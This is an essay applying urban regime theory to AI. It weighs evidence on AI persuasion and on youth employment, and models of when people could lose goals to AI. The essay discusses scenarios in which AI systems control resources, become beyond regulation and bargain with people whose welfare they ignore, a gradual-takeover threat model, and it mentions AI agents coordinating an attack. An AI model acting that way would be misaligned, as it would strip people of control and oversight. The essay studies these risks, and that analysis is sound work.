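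The human persuaders were ordinary online workers, top performers from a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems moved opinion 8.2 points further than the ordinary workers did and 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters returned after two coaching sessions, in which they could practise against the AI that had beaten them, and still trailed by 4.1 points.

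The second experiment also showed that the AI systems' advantage came from the length and speed of their replies. The debaters averaged 54 words a reply and took about a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held an AI system to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

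The AI systems also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by nearly 7 pence compared with the control group, and the AI system increased it by 21 pence.

Much of this persuasive effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and most voters won't spend a quarter of an hour reading 294-word replies from an unknown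 campaigner.

AI could supply much of the persuasion, but the public would still hold the support, because only people vote. A campaign that wanted lasting support would have to keep talking to voters, which AI makes cheap for anyone who can reach them. Hackenburg and colleagues expect influence to flow to whoever can deploy the best systems, or to the companies that build them, which can decide what positions their models will argue for. They add that low-cost persuasion might instead help small charities and grassroots groups compete with richer rivals. Their experiments can't settle which outcome is more likely, since they didn't test opposing sides' AI systems against each other.

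The findings are weaker evidence about the opportunity agenda, which needs residents to enrol and keep attending. Finishing a training course requires much more of people than giving away part of a small bonus at the end of a chat.

### Jobs and labour

A city needs labour from its residents and jobs from its employers, and AI could reduce both. The evidence is clearest for people starting work. In an August 2026 update to their study of American employment, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

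The extent of AI's role in this is disputed. A gap between groups can open for other reasons, for example if the industries that use AI most hired too many graduates a few years earlier. The update's title begins "No Widespread Displacement", and even by its account the effect is confined to some young workers. This still matters for Stone's theory, because an opportunity agenda depends on employers having entry-level jobs to promise.

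Wages are a poor early warning. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, pay rises while AI takes over the first tasks and collapses only shortly before AI can do every task. Rising wages therefore don't refute their hypothesis, but a hypothesis that predicts good news until late in the process is hard to check in time to be useful. It would help if they said what evidence in the next few years would count against it.

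Employers control most decisions about replacing workers with software. A firm that replaces its trainees owns or rents the software, and its managers choose whether to keep hiring. The Argentine bill would go further and recognise companies that need no employees for their ordinary operations. But much of what cities do still takes people, most obviously child care. Nothing in the record of 2025 and 2026 suggests that software could have looked after New York's two-year-olds.

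The table separates what AI was doing by late 2026 from what remains a projection.

| Resource | Who controls it in 2026 | What AI does now | What is projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Elected and appointed officials, courts | Supplies drafts and legal analysis | Officials follow its advice on most laws and rulings |
| Public money | Councils, legislatures and voters | Little measured effect on who pays taxes | Governments live mainly on AI profits and need taxpayers less |
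| Investment | Owners and executives of firms | Attracts very large sums; decides some trades | Firms delegate most spending decisions |
| Land | People, companies, public bodies | Its developers need sites for data centres | AI uses outbid homes; automated companies buy sites |
| Expertise | Skilled staff, and the firms that sell AI | Leads a quarter of one AI company's research, by that company's account | Cities rent most of their planning and legal skill |
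| Organisation | Civic groups, parties, messaging companies | Holds text conversations; agents have coordinated an attack | AI does most of the work of mobilising people |
| Public support | Voters and residents | Out-persuades experts in text; most of the effect fades within months | Support depends on who has the best systems or builds them |
| Jobs and labour | Employers and workers | May have reduced hiring of young people in exposed occupations | Most work no longer needs people |

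## Which human goals would be out of reach

People can lose control of a resource and still be able to achieve all their goals. New York's landlords owned the buildings and opposed the rent freeze, but the city's rent board froze their rents anyway. Anyone who claims that AI would put a goal out of reach has to show how the goal depends on the resource and why people couldn't achieve it without the holder's cooperation.

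No published study appears to do this with Stone's four types. The closest works use "regime" in other senses. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) builds on the political economist Susan Strange's idea of structural power, the ability to shape the framework in which others act. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (2026) compares thirty uses of AI by federal, state and city authorities, and finds that similar systems play different roles at each level. Neither examines what a coalition needs to carry out an agenda, so any answer is an inference from Stone's reasoning about American cities.

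### The four-condition test

A goal becomes unachievable only if it needs a resource, people have no substitute for that resource, the holder won't cooperate, and nobody can compel the holder. If any of these conditions is false, the goal is still achievable, though it may be harder to reach or depend on someone's goodwill. The rent freeze didn't need the landlords' consent. Bern needed land and bought its own over decades. New York got its places for two-year-olds because Governor Hochul cooperated, so the programme depends on her or her successor continuing to pay.

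Whether a goal is out of reach also depends on whose goal it is. For Mayor Mamdani, free buses met all four conditions in November 2026. The city needed money to replace the fares and couldn't find it, the state wouldn't pay, and a mayor can't order the legislature to pay. For New York's voters the goal was only difficult, because they also help elect the state government.

The test draws on an idea about power that the sociologist Richard Emerson set out in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) summarises the idea that a party gains power over others as they depend more on what it controls, and loses power as they find alternatives. How necessary a resource is and whether it has substitutes therefore show how much people depend on its holder. Whether the holder cooperates, or gives way under pressure, depends largely on how much it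 needs them.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models this from the holder's side. In the model, people and an AI population divide a stock of resources, and the AI doesn't care about people's welfare. People's leverage comes from the output the AI would lose without their contribution and the damage they could do to it if bargaining failed. The AI will accept a division that leaves people better off than before AI only if their total leverage exceeds the share of resources they need to be better off.

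Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in people's hands, so they need a quarter of the total to live as well as before. If the AI would lose 15 per cent of its output without people, and they could destroy another 5 per cent, their leverage is 20 per cent and the AI would accept no deal that gives them a quarter. If they could destroy 15 per cent, their leverage would be 30 per cent and such a deal would be possible. They still might not get it, because bargaining guarantees people only what they would have if it failed. Mohseni assumes that people's leverage shrinks as AI improves, but doesn't show it. The model divides resources in general, so it can't show which goals would be out of reach.

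A goal is lost only if all four conditions are true, but the conditions aren't independent. Software that replaces a city's planners leaves the city with fewer substitutes, and if it also replaces the supplier's workers, the supplier needs the city's residents less. If each condition had an even chance of being true, independently of the others, all four would be true about 6 per cent of the time. Links like these make that combination more likely.

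### Four goals and three ways of holding a resource

The table applies the test to one goal from each of Stone's regime types, under each of the three ways of holding a resource described in the previous section.

| Goal | AI supplies the resource | AI decides how to use it | AI controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping services going | In reach, but dependent on the supplier | In reach, though residents may struggle to change how services run | At risk unless staff can take over |
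| Large building programmes | In reach, perhaps at lower cost | Harder, since nobody at the fund or firm is there to persuade | Out of reach if there is no other land or capital and courts can't enforce a sale |
| Regulating the holder | Harder if the regulator rents its expertise from the firm it regulates | Harder, since managers have to take decisions back before they can comply | Out of reach unless somebody can cut off its money or computing power |
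| Widening opportunity for those with least | Harder, because employers have fewer jobs to promise | Harder still, for the same reason as building | Dependent on public jobs, while the state can raise the money |

Services are the safest goal because they need the fewest partners. The first change is in who decides the exceptions. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2026) argues that AI redistributes officials' discretion rather than simply restricting or enlarging it. A clerk who used to accept a late form may have to tell the applicant that the system has closed the case, while whoever sets the system's rules gains the power to reopen it. The service still runs, and a council could restore the clerk's discretion if it has kept clerks who know the work.

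As people use a system, they tend to lose their alternatives to it. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* describes how someone who lets an AI keep track of their commitments and preferences loses that history if they change provider, and may come to believe they can't manage alone. A housing department whose case records work in only one supplier's system is in a similar position.

Building programmes have more alternatives when the holder of a resource is reluctant to provide it. If an AI system manages a pension fund and won't finance homes, a city can look for public money, and it can use eminent domain to get the land. Competition for land is a more likely problem than refusal, and a city might find development easier than ever if it wanted data centres rather than homes.

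A court could compel an AI that controls a resource by threatening to take away its money and computing power. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that this threat works even on an agent that doesn't fear punishment, as long as it recognises that it needs the money and computing power to finish its task. But a person or a court must be able to reach the machines and accounts.

### Regulating a supplier that can leave

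Suppose a government runs its hospital bookings and benefit payments on one company's AI and wants to impose a safety rule on that company. Stone's progressive regimes face the same task. But an investor who leaves a city mostly stops putting up new buildings, and the old ones stay, whereas a company that rents out a service can take away something the public already uses.

Whether the company would leave depends on how much it would earn by staying or leaving. Suppose it makes $100 million a year in each of five countries, and the rule would cost it $60 million a year wherever it applies. If one country adopts the rule, the company still makes $40 million there by staying, so its threat to leave looks like a bluff. But if the other four will copy the rule if the company accepts it and drop the idea if it leaves, the company would make $200 million in total by staying and $400 million by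 leaving, so the threat is real. If all five countries adopt the rule together, it would earn nothing by leaving, so it stays. Only the countries' coordination differs between these cases.

How much risk of withdrawal a government should accept depends on how quickly it could replace the service. Say the rule is worth $200 million to the public over its lifetime, and each month without the service costs $40 million. A government that needs two months to switch supplier would lose $80 million if the company withdrew, so on average it gains by going ahead if the chance of withdrawal is below about 71 per cent. One that needs fifteen months would lose $600 million, so it gains only if the chance is below 25 per cent. A company that wanted to avoid regulation would therefore gain from making its service hard to replace, even if it never threatened to withdraw it.

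Regulators also need to know what a system does. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) observes that a state may retain formal authority but lack the technical capacity to verify the systems it uses in health care, education or policing. If its inspectors rely on a supplier's AI to examine that supplier's product, the regulator has no independent source of the expertise it most needs.

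Some governments can compel suppliers. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) notes that any company offering its model in China has to follow Chinese censorship law, and that Google once censored its search results under similar pressure. The United States tried a more direct method in early 2026, in a dispute over the limits that Anthropic places on how customers use its models. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that the government threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which gives it powers over private industry, and began work on procurement rules that would make AI suppliers grant it irrevocable rights to any lawful use. Both governments were pursuing their own aims, censorship in China and freer use of the models in the United States, and residents benefit from the power to compel a company only if they can steer the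 government that has it.

The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used to develop and run the most capable AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Almost every other state uses such models through cloud services and programming interfaces. These states depend on AI suppliers much as cities depend on investors, who can withdraw, but a foreign government might also cut off their access. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, cites the economist Albert Hirschman's 1945 argument that a large state can draw smaller ones into trade and then exploit their dependence. It adds that a country that dominates the refining of raw materials for AI exercises this power through export licences rather than prices.

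By the test, regulating AI suppliers was difficult in 2026 but not out of reach. Many rules don't need the supplier's cooperation, because they bind its customers. A government can forbid its own hospitals to let software refuse treatment because the hospitals can't leave, much as Santa Monica could control rents because the buildings couldn't move. Rules about how a company trains or tests its models are easier for the company to resist, since it can refuse access and leave. Regulating a supplier would be out of reach for a country that couldn't run its public services without it, had no alternative supplier, and had neither a market the supplier wanted to keep nor allies to act with.

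### A school compact when employers need fewer people

If software does the work that trainees used to do, the jobs that a school compact promises disappear. No AI system owns those jobs or decides who gets them, so courts and voters have no one to take them back from.

The invented jobs scheme used earlier shows what happens when employers need fewer trainees each year. Pupils and employers follow the same rules as before, and employers still lose interest if fewer than 300 pupils join. The scheme starts with 400 jobs on offer, which was enough for it to grow in the earlier case. Now, however, employers never offer more jobs than they need to fill, a number that starts at 500 and falls by a fifth each year.

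| Year | Trainees employers need | Pupils who join | Jobs offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 360 | 450 |
| 2 | 400 | 405 | 400 |
| 3 | 320 | 360 | 320 |
| 4 | 256 | 288 | 144 |
| 5 | about 205 | about 130 | about 65 |

The scheme fails well before employers stop needing trainees. In the fifth year they could use about 205 trainees but offer only about 65 jobs, because falling numbers have discouraged both pupils and employers. In the earlier version, a single payment for extra jobs rescued a failing scheme, but here a government would have to keep paying. To keep 400 jobs on offer, it would have to pay for 80 in the third year, 144 in the fourth, about 195 in the fifth, and eventually nearly all of them.

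Stone quotes the economic historian Karl Polanyi's remark that the rate of a change is often as important as its direction. If employers' need fell by 5 per cent a year instead of 20, the scheme would last until its tenth year, which might be long enough for a city to redesign its courses or find other employers.

Whether people have a substitute depends on the goal. If they want an income, public payments would do. If they want decent work, the state could employ them, and there is plenty of work that software doesn't do. New York's full child care pledge alone would require thousands of new staff. If they want to be needed by employers, that goal can go out of reach even though nobody refuses to cooperate, because a government can order a firm to hire a school leaver but can't make the firm need one.

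The schools' side of the compact could weaken as well. Kulveit and colleagues think that governments educate people partly because they need them, and that this investment helped turn autocracies such as South Korea and Taiwan into democracies after two generations. If they are right about governments' motives, a government that no longer needed skilled workers would have one less reason to pay for the courses. Voters who still wanted good schools for their children could give it another reason.

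### The order in which goals would go

Widening opportunity would probably weaken first, because that takes only the mildest change, which is AI doing work that people used to do. Regulating AI suppliers would come next, because it gets harder as public services come to depend on them. Building programmes would probably hold up longer because they can turn to public land and money, and routine services longer still because they need few partners. This order runs from hardest to easiest in Stone's ranking, but he ranked agendas by the kinds of resource a coalition has to assemble, whereas this order depends on whether employers or suppliers still need the people the goal is meant to serve.

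The goals would be permanently lost in a different order. The state could fund jobs for school leavers by taxing the companies that had stopped hiring, so the opportunity agenda isn't strictly out of reach until nobody can make those companies pay. The same is true of other goals that need something a powerful holder won't give. Once AI companies or systems are beyond regulation, nobody can compel them to give up anything they hold. A holder might obey safety rules and still avoid taxes, so the two conditions don't match exactly, but losing the power to regulate would put several other goals at risk at once. Being needed at work is the exception, since regulation couldn't restore it.

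Residents would probably lose basic services last, if only because whoever controlled the city's resources might need to spend little to keep services running. Services would matter most, though, since people can live without a new downtown but not without water. By the time only services were left, residents would be relying on the goodwill of whoever controlled the resources.

### What the early signs would look like

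Useful measures of opportunity are how many entry-level jobs employers offer for each person who finishes a course, and who pays for those jobs. A compact that keeps its size only because the city funds a growing share of the places is already in trouble. Falling enrolment is ambiguous, because pupils may have found something better.

To study regulation, a researcher could estimate how long each public service would take to change supplier, and whether that time is growing. They could also count how many of the regulator's staff can examine a system without help from the company that made it. Draft rules that officials soften before any vote would be another sign, though officials also soften rules for good reasons. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* similarly defines digital sovereignty as the capacity to protect data, audit systems, keep essential services running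 during disruption, change suppliers and negotiate acceptable conditions.

A city can test its services directly by running one without its AI system for a few days each year. For whole economies, Mohseni recommends tracking both what AI systems can do and how much of the labour, chips and power they need still depends on people. Kulveit and colleagues would like statisticians to measure AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital.

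Goals that people drop before anyone opposes them are the hardest to notice. Stone holds that people's preferences follow what looks feasible, and Emerson's theory is consistent with this. *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, a set of lecture notes, lists four ways for a weaker party to reduce a stronger one's advantage, and the first is to care less about whatever the stronger party controls. A young person who stops hoping for an office job escapes dependence on employers in this way. Stone warns that reformers who neglect the means to their goals risk disillusionment and the abandonment of worthy aims.

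Researchers could look for goals that have come to seem impossible by asking people what they would want if they were certain to get it, then comparing the answers with what candidates promise. For example, if several parties proposed guaranteed jobs for school leavers a few years ago and none does now, but most parents say they want them, this would suggest that the goal had come to look impossible. If parents no longer wanted the jobs even when a survey presented them as certain, something else would have changed their minds.

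Jedlička would expect resistance instead, since he thinks rival interpretations of AI can produce coalitions, policy demands and countermovements. He and Stone may both be right, about different goals. People can organise against a data centre, or against a company that threatens to switch off a hospital's software, because they have an opponent and a date. They have neither when a compact offers a few dozen fewer places each year. This guess could be tested by checking whether protests over AI concentrate on sites, companies and dismissals, and rarely address jobs that employers never advertised.

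### Goals that AI could bring within reach

AI could also reduce the resources that an agenda needs, which the reasoning so far leaves out. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) describes how AI can help organisations by sorting incoming cases, proposing options that would otherwise take a lot of effort to find, condensing long documents, and letting managers test trade-offs as often as they like. Progressive coalitions usually rely on middle-class volunteers for attention, search and coordination, among other things. With the same tools, a poorer neighbourhood might be able to read a zoning plan, find its weak points and get people to a hearing.

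*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that advanced AI could find the most resource-efficient ways to meet people's needs. Societies could then provide for those needs through universal public services and choose among the options by direct democracy. This depends on policies that limit inequality and share the benefits, and a coalition would first have to win those policies with the resources it has now.

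*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proves that adding options can't lower the best result available, provided the old options remain at the same cost and with the same value. A city that buys AI planning software meets that condition if it keeps its planners, but not if it lets them go, because its old way of working is then no longer available at the old price.

Cheaper expertise also helps only if a lack of expertise was holding the agenda back. Free legal advice does not help a training scheme that has no jobs to offer. Opponents will have the same tools, so a landlords' association can answer a tenants' association in an afternoon.

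Even so, the objection is largely right about goals such as rent control, building standards and minimum wages for city contractors. These need expertise, organisation and legal authority, and they apply to things that can't easily leave the city. In the next few years AI may well put more of these goals within reach than it puts out of reach. It helps much less with goals that depend on private employers or on suppliers of AI.

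### Resources that people can't hand over

Votes, trust and the effort of finishing a course seem safe because only people can supply them, but a contribution can be essential to a goal and still be of no use to whoever holds the other resources. American horses and mules were as strong as ever when tractors replaced them, yet Mohseni notes that most of their population disappeared. People, unlike horses, have votes and property, so the comparison shows only that keeping a resource doesn't guarantee being needed for it.

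Consent also loses value when it is easy to get elsewhere. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal. If a data centre company needs only one town's approval and twenty would accept, competition between the towns lets it offer almost nothing. Towns that refused to bid against one another could ask for much more, as unions do when they raise wages.

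Laws can protect people whom nobody needs, as they now protect many children and pensioners. Mohseni replies that somebody has to enforce such laws. If people lose all leverage, enforcement comes either from another AI, whose attitude to people then matters, or from a constraint built into the AI itself. On this argument, people's protection would depend on the enforcer, but that doesn't prove that enforcement would fail.

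### Public ownership and national power

Imbroscio's point that governments can own what business usually supplies also applies to AI. A state could build public data centres and run models on them, so no supplier could threaten to leave. This would make the goal of regulation much more secure, provided the state could also recruit the engineers it needed.

A public owner can still be hard to deal with. A government with its own AI income would be more like an oil state than like Bern, where voters had to approve the city's plans. The remedy is to give voters rights over the public assets from the start, for instance by requiring a ballot before the state can sell or lease them. Mohseni similarly advises people to secure today's terms while they can still stop the process, because a party whose power is growing can't credibly promise to keep them.

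Cities may be too pessimistic a guide, because national governments can tax and compel in ways that no mayor can. Owners can move money out of Atlanta more easily than out of the United States, and a national parliament doesn't need a state legislature's permission to raise a tax. This objection is sound for the largest countries and for groups of countries that act together, but weaker for the many countries that rent their AI from abroad.

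National power also depends on people. Kulveit and colleagues note that governments rule through police, soldiers and officials who can refuse orders, and that the threat of revolt restrains even autocrats. AI could do much of that work, making the state better able to compel a company and its rulers less afraid of citizens. The government could then easily regulate companies, but residents would have lost their means of deciding what the regulation was for.

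### From cities to societies

Stone wrote that a regime can be "national or local", so he didn't confine his reasoning to cities. He assumed open elections and mainly private investment, which also exist in most of the countries whose companies and governments are adopting AI fastest. China is the main exception. His reasoning is therefore most useful for the early steps, such as employers leaving a compact. If elections stopped deciding anything, or if AI systems made most investments for their own purposes, his theory would explain little about who could still achieve what.

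The test also depends on a correct list of necessary resources. Santa Monica and New York regulated rents without the private investment on Stone's progressive list, so anyone who applied the test with that list would have wrongly judged their goal unachievable. A list drawn from past programmes may also leave out something that people have always supplied without anyone noticing, which could make a goal look more achievable than it is.

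A city that fails can get help from outside, as Newark's schools did from the state, and its residents can move. A society has fewer places to turn, and humanity as a whole has none. But companies' threat to leave is also weakest at the global scale, because a company that can leave Zurich or Boston has nowhere to go if every country adopts the same rule. Governments can't use that advantage until they can agree on a rule and check that everyone is following it.
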